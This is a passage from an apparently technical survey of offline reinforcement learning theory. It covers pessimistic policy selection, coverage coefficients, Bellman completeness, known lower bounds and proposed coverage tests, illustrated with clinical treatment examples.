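The method starts with a large set of candidate value functions. If a candidate is correct for policy π, its value for today's treatment equals, on average, today's reward plus γ times its value for whatever π does next. The method measures how badly each candidate violates this equation on the data and discards those whose violations are too large to be due to chance. Random outcomes would make even the true function look inconsistent, so the method first subtracts the smallest error that any candidate achieves in predicting the same totals. The remaining candidates are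 called the version space. The policy's lower bound is the lowest starting value that any of them gives it, and the analyst picks the policy with the highest lower bound. As long as the true value function remains in the version space for every policy, the proof above applies unchanged.

The version space bounds the policy as a whole, so errors in different places can cancel, as they did for the policy that gives half the patients nothing and half 20 mg. With pointwise margins, the penalty for that policy is the average of the margins at 0 and 20 mg, which is 2.3 × β/√n. With the same β, the version space penalty is 1.4 × β/√n, the margin at the policy's mean dose of 10 mg. For linear problems with d features and few actions, Xie and colleagues' bound requires about d times fewer records than Jin and colleagues' bound.

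Pointwise margins are not always worse, though. Li and colleagues show that in one-visit linear problems, both approaches amount to drawing a region of plausible parameters around the best fit and assuming the worst point in it. The region is a ball for the version space and a box for a generalization of pointwise margins. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is at least as good as the ball's.

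Comparing every possible policy would take far too long in a large problem, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical version. It uses a subroutine that finds the worst plausible value function for one policy at a time, and it is oracle-efficient, meaning that it is fast if the subroutine is. The method begins with a policy that uses every treatment equally often. In each round it finds the worst plausible value function for the current policy, multiplies each treatment's probability by exp(η × its value under that function), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After K rounds, the final policy picks one of the K policies at random for each patient and follows it throughout. As Jiang and Xie explain, the method can't switch straight to the best treatment under the worst-case function, because that function changes when the policy does. The gradual updates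 add an error that shrinks as 1/√K.

### Matching the best covered policy

Jiang and Xie set out the guarantees with and without pessimism in the same form. For a dataset of n records, the shortfall against any comparator is at most about

without pessimism: K × √(largest C_π of any policy / n)
with pessimism: K × √(C_π of the comparator / n)

K is the same factor in both lines. It grows with the largest possible total reward, the effective number of visits, and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and value functions. Both results also assume that the set of candidate value functions is rich enough, which includes being Bellman complete.

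In the clinic with four treatments, "always A" had a coefficient of 1.7 and "always C" had 100. With D excluded, an analyst who maximizes estimated return would need about 60 times as many records as a pessimist to get the same bound against "always A". If D is allowed, that analyst's bound becomes infinite, while the pessimist's bound barely changes. Both bounds are upper limits, so maximizing estimated return may do much better on a particular dataset than its bound guarantees.

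The pessimistic bound holds for every comparator at once. The learned policy's true value is therefore at least about

the maximum over π of [J(π) − K × √(C_π / n)].

Pessimism guarantees that the learned policy nearly matches the best covered policy. A slightly worse policy with many records can give a stronger guarantee than the best policy with few. If D is a cure that the doctors never tried, the guarantee does not limit how far the learned policy can fall short of "always D". If every policy with good coverage is bad, the learned policy may be bad too.

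A guarantee can still be useful when the data cover only part of what the comparator does. If the comparator is the mixed policy, Xie and colleagues' bound can count the tenth of patients who get C as covered, with a density ratio of 10. It can also count them as uncovered and add 10% of the gap between the highest and lowest values that the surviving functions give C. Their theorem holds for every such split, so the analyst gets the tightest bound without having to choose the split.

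### Never worse than the doctors

A pessimistic policy can be worse than the policy that produced the data. Suppose the doctors used 100 treatments four times each, with an average of 0.8 for each treatment, and used treatment Z 100 times, with an average of 0.5. If these averages are accurate, the doctors' policy is worth 0.74. Subtracting a margin of 1/√n, where n is the number of times a treatment was used, gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for each rare treatment and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for Z. The pessimistic policy therefore gives everyone Z and does 0.24 worse than the doctors' policy. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a shortfall of up to twice the doctors' average margin of 0.42, or 0.84.

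Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing each policy with the doctors' policy in every plausible scenario. They treat learning as a game. One player, the actor, proposes a policy, and the other, the critic, looks for a scenario consistent with the data in which that policy does worse than the doctors. The actor therefore tries to maximize

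the minimum over plausible scenarios of [J(π) − J(π_ref)],

where π_ref is the reference policy, here the doctors'. Copying the doctors scores exactly zero in every scenario, so the best policy by this measure scores at least zero. If the truth is one of the scenarios, that policy really is at least as good as the doctors'. Researchers call this safe policy improvement, and the method relative pessimism.

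The argument works only if the set of plausible scenarios contains the true one, the actor can copy the reference policy, and the optimization succeeds. Cheng and colleagues state the last condition as the actor having no regret in the game, which a real training run may not achieve. Their guarantee of doing at least as well as the doctors holds across a wide range of levels of pessimism, because making the critic more pessimistic adds scenarios to the set without removing the true one. Competing with the best covered policy takes more careful tuning.

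Jiang and Xie describe a 2023 result by Bhardwaj and colleagues that allows any fixed policy as the reference, not only the one that produced the data. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the learned policy is never worse than the reference. For the learned policy to compete with other covered policies, the data must also cover the reference. The doctors' policy automatically meets this second condition when it is the reference, because its coefficient is 1.

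### The case against pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory really favours pessimism. They study bandits with a fixed number of records for each option, and rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average + α/√n.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it pick the highest average, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that these rules have nearly the same worst-case loss for any α within a suitable range. The option with the fewest records determines the worst case. An optimistic rule can lose by choosing that option when it is bad but looks good, and a pessimistic rule can lose by rejecting it when it is good but looks uncertain. If B really is worth 1.0, the pessimistic rule, which chose A, loses 0.4 per patient.

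They also prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem. Any rule that does well on one problem can do worse than a rival on another by an arbitrarily large factor. In a related result for problems with many visits, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same bound on the number of records needed for a pessimistic method as for one that maximizes estimated return.

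The disagreement is mostly about which problems to include in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues fix the record counts and let any option be the best one, even one with hardly any records. The guarantees for pessimism instead assume that the data covers the best policy to a given degree. Within that set of problems, the rules do differ in worst-case performance, as Rashidinejad and colleagues showed for logs in which most records are of the best action.

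Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism in a similar way. They divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this measure, pessimism is within a factor of about √log n of the best possible, where n is the total number of records, while the other two rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. But the division makes a large loss count for less when the best option has few records, which is where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues present the measure as a description of when pessimism helps, and it doesn't establish which rule an analyst should use.

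In their simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data concentrated on a good option, and optimism did best when the data neglected the good options. Suppose five of ten treatments, picked at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one record each. Pessimism then has a better bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. In practice, doctors tend to prefer treatments that work, which should favour pessimism further.

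### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible. When the true environment is known, maximizing return is the same as minimizing regret. Jiang and Xie point out that the two goals can lead to different policies when the analyst optimizes for the worst case.

In the original bandit, A's value lies between about 0.56 and 0.64, and B's between 0.04 and 1. Always giving A guarantees a return of at least 0.56, the highest guarantee of any policy. But B might be worth 1, so the worst-case regret of always giving A is 0.44. The worst-case regret of always giving B is 0.60, which occurs if A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 0.04.

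Giving B to 42% of patients at random and A to the rest lowers worst-case regret to 0.26, below that of giving everyone A or everyone B, because some patients get the better treatment whichever one it is. But this policy guarantees an average score of only 0.34. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes will prefer to give everyone A, while one who is mainly worried about missing a better treatment may prefer the mixture. More careful statistics can't settle the choice, because it depends on the analyst's goal.

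### Data on how to recover

In problems with no natural end, the analyst may care about the long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, prove that even if a good policy spends almost all of its time in a few states, data on those states alone is not enough.

In a clinical version of the example, patients score 1 for each month in remission and 0 for each month in relapse. Each state has two drugs. In remission, one drug always prevents relapse and the other allows a relapse once in a million patient-months. In relapse, one drug restores remission in 1 patient in 20 each month and the other never does. Under the best policy, every patient eventually reaches remission and stays there. Suppose the log contains a million records of each remission drug but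 only 20 of each relapse drug.

There is about a 13% chance that nobody in this log ever changes state, so the analyst must guess which drug is which. One guess in four combines the drug that occasionally causes relapse with the drug that never cures it. Under that policy, every patient eventually relapses and never recovers, so the long-run average is 0 instead of 1. Collecting more remission records doesn't fix the general problem, because a log of any size can miss a side effect that is rare enough.

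Records of relapse fix it, and the number required doesn't grow with the rest of the dataset. If T is the expected time the best policy takes to return to a state it regularly visits, Zurek and colleagues show that a number of records proportional to T² is enough for each state and the action the policy takes there, ignoring logarithmic factors. A number proportional to T can be too few. In a discounted problem that starts in remission, relapses this rare would barely affect the return, so the usual guarantees would hardly reflect the danger. A log from a very successful clinic could easily contain too few relapses for an algorithm to learn how to treat one.

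### Low regret can still mean harm

All of these guarantees concern the reward the analyst wrote down. The pessimistic guarantee depends on the density ratios of the comparator policy, and pessimism does not limit how far the policy the clinic adopts can depart from the data. The limit on unmeasured harm depends on the adopted policy's density ratios.

When B had ten perfect results, the pessimist switched everyone to it. B made up only 10 of the 1,010 records, so the new policy's coefficient is 101. If the doctors' prescribing causes liver damage in 1 patient in 10,000, all of it from B, and the stated reward doesn't count it, the new policy will cause it in about 1 patient in 100. The analyst's lower bound on the stated reward can still be correct. Relative pessimism doesn't prevent this either, since it only ensures that the new policy scores at least as well as the doctors.

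More data can make this problem worse. If 1% of the patients in a log of one million received B, then B has 10,000 records and a margin of only about 0.014. The pessimist would switch everyone to B for an improvement of little more than 0.01 in the average score, and an unmeasured harm could become 100 times as common. With unlimited records the margins disappear, and pessimism maximizes the stated reward among the treatments in the log. An analyst who also wants to limit unmeasured harm has to cap the density ratios separately and keep the cap as the data grows.

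## When is good coverage still not enough?

Without a rich enough set of candidate value functions, learning can fail even on data that covers every policy well.

Supervised learning, such as predicting a diagnosis from a scan, only requires realizability, meaning that the candidate functions include the right one. Each scan has a fixed label, so the analyst can measure every candidate's error and keep the best one. The long-term value of a treatment has no such label. The records contain today's reward and the patient's next state, but the analyst has to estimate the value of that next state, so the target changes whenever the estimate does.

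### Fitting to a moving target

Fitted value estimation starts with a guess at the value function. For each record, the analyst adds the reward to γ times the guessed value of the next state. The analyst then fits a function to these totals and repeats the process with the fitted function as the new guess.

Suppose new patients become long-term patients at their second visit and remain so. The treatment does nothing, so all rewards and true values are zero. The analyst assumes that the value for a long-term patient is exactly twice the value for a new one, so the candidates are pairs of values (θ, 2θ). These include the true values, at θ = 0. Half the records come from new patients and half from long-term patients, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

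If the first guess is (1, 2), the target for both kinds of patient is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. No candidate gives both kinds the value 1.9, and the best fit is (1.14, 2.28). Each further round multiplies the estimates by 1.14, and after 50 rounds the estimated value for a new patient is about 700. More records wouldn't help, and coverage is already good, with a coefficient of 1.9. Jiang and Xie trace this kind of failure to a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. They note that training with deep neural networks often diverges too.

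Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that applying one step of the backward calculation to any candidate gives another candidate. Here one step takes (1, 2) to (1.9, 1.9), which isn't a candidate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that realizability concerns only the final answer, while completeness also concerns the targets along the way.

Adding candidates can break completeness. In this example, a set containing only (0, 0) is complete. Adding the other pairs (θ, 2θ) breaks completeness, and adding every possible pair of values restores it. An analyst whose model fits badly therefore can't count on a richer model to help.

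Reweighting the records can also stop the divergence. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) bounds the error of a reweighted method by a multiple of the best candidate's error, without assuming completeness. If the analyst weights the clinic's records by the policy's occupancy, long-term patients get 95% of the weight. Each round then multiplies the estimates by 0.96, so they shrink towards zero. But to weight the records this way, the analyst has to know or estimate the density ratios.

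Another option is to pick the candidate that comes closest to satisfying its own equation. In this example, that candidate is (0, 0). When outcomes are random, the analyst has to separate the candidate's error from chance variation in the outcomes. Two independent outcomes from the same state and treatment would make this possible, but only a simulator can provide them. The correction in the version-space method works without a simulator but again relies on completeness.

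These failures are specific to particular methods, but the following results apply to every method, because each result is based on problems that require different decisions but produce nearly identical data.

### Errors that double at every visit

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value function is exactly linear in d known features and that the data varies as much as possible in every feature direction. They prove that even under these favorable assumptions, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take about (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of visits.

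With eight features, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each visit. The policy is in the special state at every visit, but the records contain only ordinary states. The special state's features combine those of ordinary states in a way that makes it worth twice as much as an ordinary state whose first action leads to the next special state. The special state's value therefore doubles with each visit further from the end.

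The only informative rewards in the records come at the last visit, where ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 at random. The average reward is either 0 or 1/2^H, where H is the number of visits. The policy's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 10 visits, the analyst must distinguish an average of 0 from one of about 0.001, which takes on the order of a million records. With 20 visits, it takes about a trillion. With a single visit, ordinary regression needs only a number of records proportional to d.

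The special state's feature-based coverage coefficient is only 8, but with more than one visit, the guarantee based on that coefficient also requires completeness, which fails here. The special state's raw density ratio is infinite, so this example doesn't show whether small density ratios would have been enough.

### Records that get in the way

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that good coverage may not be enough even when the set of candidates contains the value function of every policy. In their main construction, that set has only two members, and no policy's density ratio exceeds 16 at any visit.

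In a clinical version, standard care is worth 0.375, and the alternative is to refer patients to a specialist. The specialist has a private list of drug recipes and picks one at random for each patient. There are two possible cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all recipes on the specialist's list | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a cure with a recipe on the list | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of remission with a recipe off the list | 3/4 | 1/2 |
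| Value of remission (a cure is worth 1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Best choice | Standard care | Referral |

One set of records shows which recipe the specialist gave each referred patient. A second set, not linked to the first, shows what happened to patients on recipes drawn evenly from those on and off the list. In both cases, 1/8 of the outcomes are cures, 3/8 are remissions and 1/2 are failures. The records don't show what remission is worth, and coverage doesn't require them to, because no policy available to the clinic leads to remission.

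The analyst can tell the cases apart only by seeing the same recipe more than once. The candidate functions don't help, because in each case every recipe has the same value whether or not it is on the list. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

The extra records cause the failure. If the log contained only recipes on the list, the analyst could read the cure rate directly from it. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, had found a small problem in which data on unreachable states made their algorithm fail even with unlimited records. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage and show that it can make any algorithm fail. Their result shows that the usual kind of coverage can't replace completeness, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*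 presents completeness and coverage of a good policy's states as alternatives.

Completeness fails here because combining the values from case 1 with the outcomes in case 2 gives recipes on the list a value of 1/2 and those off it a value of 1/6. A complete set would therefore need a separate function for every possible list.

Foster and colleagues' second theorem covers data that real policies produced, such as a clinic's records, which would not include states the clinic can't reach. Its construction stacks many layers of hidden lists, so that every state is reachable but some only rarely. The number of records needed then grows with the smallest of three terms: the number of states, a term exponential in the coverage coefficient C, and a term exponential in the effective number of visits. The term in C is 2^(C/32), which is only 4 at C = 64 but over a million at C = 640.

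### Knowing the values but not the safe choice

Adding completeness makes all-policy coverage sufficient. Single-policy coverage is also sufficient if the set is complete and contains every policy's value function. But many practical methods estimate only the optimal value function, which gives the value of each treatment if all later decisions are the best possible. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a complete set containing this function is not enough when the data covers the best policy.

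Their construction has three visits, told here as a clinical story:

1. The doctor gives drug u or drug v. One scores 1 half the time and otherwise 0. The other scores 1 slightly more often, with probability 1/2 + Δ.
2. The patient has one of a huge number of test profiles. Half the profiles belong to group A and half to group B, but the profiles don't show which. The drug with the higher score leads to a random profile in B, and the other drug to one in A. There is no decision to make.
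3. Patients from group A now have condition A, and the rest have condition B. Standard care, z, scores 0 in condition A and 1 in condition B. There are also two experimental treatments, x and y. One scores 1 in condition A and 0 in condition B, and the other scores −2 in both.

This gives four families of problems:

| Family | Drug leading to A | Drug leading to B | Treatment that works in condition A | Harmful treatment |
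|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | v | x | y |
| 2 | u | v | y | x |
| 3 | v | u | x | y |
| 4 | v | u | y | x |

Each family contains one problem for every way of dividing the profiles into two equal groups. The doctors gave u and v equally often and always used standard care at the third visit. The best policy gives the drug that leads to B and then standard care, for a total of 3/2 + Δ, and its coverage coefficient is only 2.

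Four candidate functions are enough for all of these problems. A doctor who knew everything would score 1 at the third visit in either condition, so every profile has an optimal value of 1. The two drugs are worth 3/2 and 3/2 + Δ, in either order. Combining the two possible orders with the two possible roles for x and y gives four functions. The set is also complete, because working back one step from the third visit always gives every profile a value of 1, and working back another step gives one of the two possible orders for the drugs.

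But the records never show the analyst x or y, and picking one at random in condition A scores −1/2 on average. Standard care scores 0 there, so it is the sensible choice. For this analyst, condition A is much worse than condition B, and choosing the wrong drug lowers the score by 1 + Δ.

The analyst could try to work out which drug leads to B by comparing the drugs' scores at the first visit, which takes about 1/Δ² records. The analyst could also try to match profiles. Some records show the profile that followed each drug, and others show the condition that followed each profile, so a profile that appears in both kinds of record would give the answer. As in the birthday problem, finding the first match takes about as many records as the square root of the number of profiles. The candidate functions don't reveal the groups, because they give every profile the same value.

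If Δ is 0.001 and each group has a trillion profiles, the proof implies that any method given 15,000 records of each visit loses at least 1/4 on average over the possible problems. In a one-visit problem, a method that confused two treatments whose values differ by 0.001 would lose only 0.001. Copying the doctors loses (1 + Δ)/2, and with very few records no method can do much better on average.

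The analyst in this example knows the optimal value of every profile exactly and the optimal value of each drug to within Δ, but can't tell which drug is safe to give without knowing each drug's value when standard care follows. This missing information is also why the result doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees for pessimism. Under a policy that always uses standard care, profiles in A are worth 0 and those in B are worth 1, so a set containing that policy's value function for every possible grouping would be enormous.

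Linking each patient's visits would solve this version of the problem, since a single history shows where a drug leads. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore add many middle visits to the construction. At each one, the doctors take an action half the time, on average, that moves the patient to a random profile from either group. With 24 visits, only about one in a million histories that include the drug choice still shows which drug the patient started on. The best policy never takes this randomizing action, and its coefficient is still at most 4.

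### Estimation and decision

The choice of pessimistic rule matters. The rules described earlier find the lowest plausible value of each policy. A set of optimal value functions doesn't give the values of other policies, so some methods instead find the scenario with the lowest optimal value and use the best policy for that scenario. Liu, Snyder and Wei give an example with two treatments. In one scenario, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the other, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. The second scenario has the lower optimal value, so these methods choose y and lose 1 if the first scenario is true, whereas choosing x can lose at most 0.02.

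Their own method considers every scenario whose optimal value function is consistent with the data. It chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, to minimize the largest value of

shortfall in the scenario − λ × mismatch of the scenario.

The mismatch measures how badly the plausible value functions violate the scenario's equations, averaged over the visits of that scenario's own best policy. The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The smallest achievable value of this maximum is the decision complexity. The true shortfall is then at most

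decision complexity + λ × estimation error,

where the estimation error is the mismatch of the true scenario. Under completeness, it is roughly proportional to the best policy's coverage coefficient divided by the number of records.

In the three-visit example, the rival scenarios have a mismatch of only Δ², so the decision complexity is at least about 1/2 − λΔ². With Δ at 0.001, λ would have to be in the hundreds of thousands to bring the complexity near zero, and the estimation error would be multiplied by that same factor. Collecting more records reduces the estimation error, but the decision gets no easier until the records rule out the rival scenarios.

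Liu, Snyder and Wei give three conditions that limit the decision complexity.

If there is a **value gap**, meaning that the best treatment beats the second best by at least Δ in every state, then with the best choice of λ the shortfall is at most 2(H/Δ) × √(estimation error). The three-visit example has such a gap, but it is so small that the bound is useless without a very large dataset.

Regularization adds a penalty to the objective for departing from a reference policy, such as a KL penalty. A small error in the values then causes only a small change in the best policy, and the number of records needed grows as 1/ε² for a shortfall of ε. This shortfall is measured with the penalty included, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the original reward alone. The constants can also be large. With three visits and a KL penalty of strength 1, the bound is about 1,100 times the square root of the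 estimation error. At strength 0.1, it is about 98,000 times the square root.

With a KL penalty, the three-visit example can't satisfy all the assumptions. If the reference policy is the doctors' policy, the penalty rules out x and y, the value of condition A becomes 0, and none of the four functions is correct any more. If the reference policy sometimes uses x and y, the best penalized policy does too, and the data doesn't cover that policy.

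When the decision is a continuous dose, there can be no gap in value between the best action and the rest, because 10.01 mg is nearly as good as 10 mg. Instead, the value can fall by at least κ × distance^β as the action's features move away from those of the best action. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε² if the value falls in proportion to the distance (β = 1), and as 1/ε⁴ if it falls with the square of the distance (β = 2). This result also assumes that the optimal value function is linear in known features and that similar actions have similar values under every policy.

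Any of these must be combined with a condition that keeps the estimation error small, such as completeness or a set of candidate density ratios that includes the best policy's. The same analysis gives the first guarantee with general function classes for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic method.

### How much the worst cases matter

A lower bound of this kind proves that hard problems exist, not that they are common. Its constants can also make it weak. With a million states, Foster and colleagues' proof of their main theorem rules out success only for datasets of about five records or fewer. With 10¹⁸ states, the limit rises to about 50,000 records. Twenty lab tests with eight possible results each would produce that many states, but real test results usually carry some information about the patient's condition, while the hard examples depend on states whose differences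 the candidate functions can't represent.

However, part of the three-visit example is common in practice. Doctors often leave some treatments untried, and an optimal value function is calculated as if later doctors will know which of them works. It can make a bad condition look harmless because a cure exists, even though nobody has identified it.

The table shows which combinations of assumptions are enough to learn a good policy from a reasonable number of records. It mostly follows a summary by Liu, Snyder and Wei.

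| Value functions in the candidate set | Coverage | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's, linear in known features | Every feature direction | None | No |
| Every policy's | All-policy | None | No |
| The optimal one | Pushforward | None | Yes |
| The optimal one | All-policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Every policy's | Single-policy | Completeness | Yes |
| The optimal one | Single-policy | Completeness | No |
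| The optimal one | Single-policy | Completeness and a linear set | Yes |

Xie and Jiang use pushforward coverage, which means that no decision in any state makes a next state more than C times as likely as it is in the data. This condition is very hard to meet. If each decision in a given state always leads to the same next state, every state that can follow another must make up at least 1/C of the data, so there can be at most C such states.

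Some cases fall between realizability and completeness. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) allows the backward step to lead outside the candidate set and shows that the difficulty then depends on how the results align with the set. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and all-policy coverage are enough when every decision has only one possible result, because there is then no luck to separate from error. Deterministic transitions aren't enough in Wang and colleagues' example, where the density ratios are infinite.

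Low-rank dynamics guarantee completeness. Suppose each treatment puts the patient in one of three disease stages, with known probabilities, and the next test results depend only on the stage. Whatever values the analyst gives to the test results, each stage has a single average value, and the expected value of the next visit is the average of those three numbers weighted by the stage probabilities. If the rewards are also linear in these probabilities, the linear functions of the probabilities form a complete set, however many test results are possible. Jiang and Xie add that for any such problem, some dataset covers every policy with a coefficient of at most the number of treatments times the rank, which is 12 for four treatments and three stages.

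None of these lower bounds apply to one-visit problems. These problems have no next state to value, so one backward step from any candidate gives the reward function, and realizability and completeness become the same assumption. Fine-tuning a language model is a one-visit problem when the whole response counts as one action, although the density ratios of whole responses can still be very large.

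## Can anyone check from the data alone that coverage holds?

Every guarantee so far depends on a coverage coefficient, which analysts can rarely calculate. They can calculate it from counts when there is only one visit, but with many visits it also depends on where the new policy would lead, which, as Jiang and Xie noted, analysts usually don't know.

Suppose doctors flipped a coin at each of ten visits to decide whether to give a drug, and an analyst is considering a policy of giving it every time. If the drug's effects wear off between visits, the coefficient is 2, as in the earlier coin-flip examples. But if ten courses in a row cause a new condition that appears at the eleventh visit, the coefficient is 1,024, because every patient gets ten courses under the new policy and only 1 in 1,024 does under the doctors' coin flips. There is a 38% chance that nobody in a log of 1,000 patients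 had ten courses, and the analyst could not tell from such a log which coefficient is correct.

An online learner could check by trying the policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei point out that an offline learner's policy can't help test whether a model is plausible, because the data is already fixed. Some theory avoids the problem by assumption. For example, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) treats an upper bound on the coverage coefficient as known. Version-space pessimism doesn't require a value for the coefficient, but the size of its guarantee still depends on it.

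*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) calls most pessimistic guarantees unverifiable. A pessimistic method may return a near-optimal policy, but the analyst can't confirm this without evidence on the alternatives. To show that treatment A is within 0.05 of the best, the analyst must rule out every treatment that might beat it by more than that. Ruling out a treatment that is 0.3 worse takes about 1/36 as many records as ruling out one that is 0.05 worse. If nobody tried a treatment, records of other treatments can't rule it out, however many there are. A lower bound on A's own value is easier to establish, since in a one-visit problem it needs only records of A.

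### Coverage in language models

The tuned model and the reference model each assign a probability to any response, so an analyst can calculate the ratio of the two exactly. Finding the largest ratio among all possible responses is much harder. In the earlier case, tuning raised the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand. A sample of 100 responses from the tuned model misses that response 90% of the time, and the average ratio then appears to be about 1 instead of 2.

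The reference model is also only a stand-in for the data that trained the reward model. If the compared responses came from other sources, the analyst may be unable to calculate how likely those sources were to produce a given response. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) keeps the behaviour policy and the reference policy separate, and measures how well the behaviour policy covers the best policy under a KL penalty. This measure of coverage changes with the strength of the penalty.

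Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The reference model gives that response 1% of the time, but it makes up only 0.1% of the data. With a penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives it 2.7% of the time, which is 2.7 times the reference model's rate and 27 times its share of the data. With a strength of 0.2, the best policy gives it 60% of the time, and the ratios are 60 and 600. An analyst who compares the policy only with the reference model would underestimate its ratio to the data by a factor of ten.

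### A test that a bad policy can pass

Steier proposes a test called CoverageGate. The analyst fits a model of how states change and simulates the new policy in it. A classifier then learns to tell simulated visits from recorded ones, and its probabilities give an estimated density ratio for each record. The policy passes if three conditions hold at every visit:

- The effective sample size, (sum of ratios)² / (sum of squared ratios), is at least 200.
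- The 99th percentile of the ratios is at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the records' leverage scores is at most 0.5. A record has high leverage when few others resemble it in their features.

Steier presents these thresholds as practical defaults. In an example with 5,000 runs of random movement on a 10 × 10 grid, a learned policy has an effective sample size of 74 and fails, so even a large log can fail.

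A policy can also pass the test when it shouldn't. Suppose the clinic with four treatments has 10,000 records, and a policy gives A to 90% of patients and the untried treatment D to 10%. The 6,000 records of A have a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of zero. The effective sample size is 6,000, the 99th percentile of the ratios is 1.5 and the leverage scores are tiny, so the policy passes even though its coefficient is infinite. This happens because the test calculates ratios only for treatments in the log, and D isn't there. The average ratio across the log would reveal the missing 10%, since it is 0.9 when it should be 1, but the test doesn't check the average.

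The simulation is another weakness. In the coin-flip clinic, a model fitted to a log without the new condition is unlikely to predict it. The simulated patients stay in states that appear in the log, the effective sample size is about 500, and the policy passes. Steier lists a confidence interval for the coefficient as an open problem, mainly because density ratios are hard to estimate when states have many features.

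### Substitutes for a margin of error

Pessimistic value iteration avoids the coefficient by attaching a margin to each estimate. The formula for the margin in linear models doesn't apply to neural networks, so practitioners use substitutes.

One substitute is to fit an ensemble of many models and use their disagreement as the margin, but this misses any error that the models share. In the earlier clinic example, half the patients got nothing and half got 10 mg of a drug. The benefit rises by 0.02 per mg until the drug turns toxic at 15 mg. Suppose there are 10,000 records, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst fits 100 straight lines, each to a different resampling of the records. At 20 mg their predictions cluster around 0.40 with a spread of about 0.03, and all of them are badly wrong because the drug is toxic at that dose. If the analyst uses decision trees instead,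 the disagreement doesn't grow with distance from the data. A tree predicts the same outcome for any dose above the highest one in the data, so the predictions of 100 trees vary as little at 1,000 mg as at 10 mg.

Another substitute applies the linear formula to the last layer of a neural network, treating that layer's outputs as the features φ. Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee. The formula assumes features fixed in advance, but the network learned these features from the same data. If no patient in the log had kidney failure, nothing in training made the network respond to it. A patient with kidney failure may then get the same features as a healthy patient, and so the same small margin.

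Density models estimate how common an input is in the data, and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far it is from similar records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives code for a score based on the distance to recorded actions, but advises taking the state into account in real systems. If adults often received 10 mg and children never did, a score based only on the dose would give a child's 10 mg dose a distance of zero. Adding the patient's age and weight helps, but then recording weight in grams instead of kilograms can change which patients count as similar.

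Other scores, such as state-action coverage (SACo), describe a whole dataset. SACo counts the distinct state-action pairs, usually relative to a reference dataset. The clinic's log contains three of the four treatments. Adding a single record of the fourth, D, would raise the count to its maximum, but "always D" would then have a coefficient of about 10,000.

SACo can still help predict which datasets will be useful. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that some algorithms did better on datasets with high SACo. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which concerns games with very many players, SACo correlated strongly with performance and was usually a better predictor than the quality of the recorded play. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) also found coverage more important than quality in scheduling problems,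 but cautioned that the coverage and quality scores don't establish whether there is enough data around the states a good policy uses. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called its own findings on state-space coverage unsatisfying.

### Tuning without a trial

Without a reliable margin, the analyst has to choose how cautious to be. Suppose treatment A averages 0.60 over 1,000 records, B averages 0.80 over ten, and the analyst subtracts α/√n from each average, where n is the number of records. The analyst then picks B if α is 0.6 but A if α is 0.8. The smaller α is the better choice if B's true average is 0.7, and the larger one is better if it is 0.5, but ten records are too few to tell which is the case.

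*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests loosening the constraint if the policy doesn't improve on the recorded behaviour, and tightening it if predicted values are high but the policy performs poorly when run. An analyst who has only the dataset can't run the policy. The same problem arises when choosing the strength of the chi-squared penalty on a language model.

The obvious replacement for a trial is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from old records. Importance sampling can need exponentially many records, and methods that fit value functions have their own settings to choose, such as the size of the network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the evaluation methods used to tune the training must themselves be tuned. The data must also cover the policy being evaluated. Less cautious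 settings tend to produce policies further from the data, whose estimates are less reliable. An analyst who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the highest estimate therefore favors policies whose values are overestimated, which is the mistake that pessimism was meant to prevent.

### Choosing between value functions

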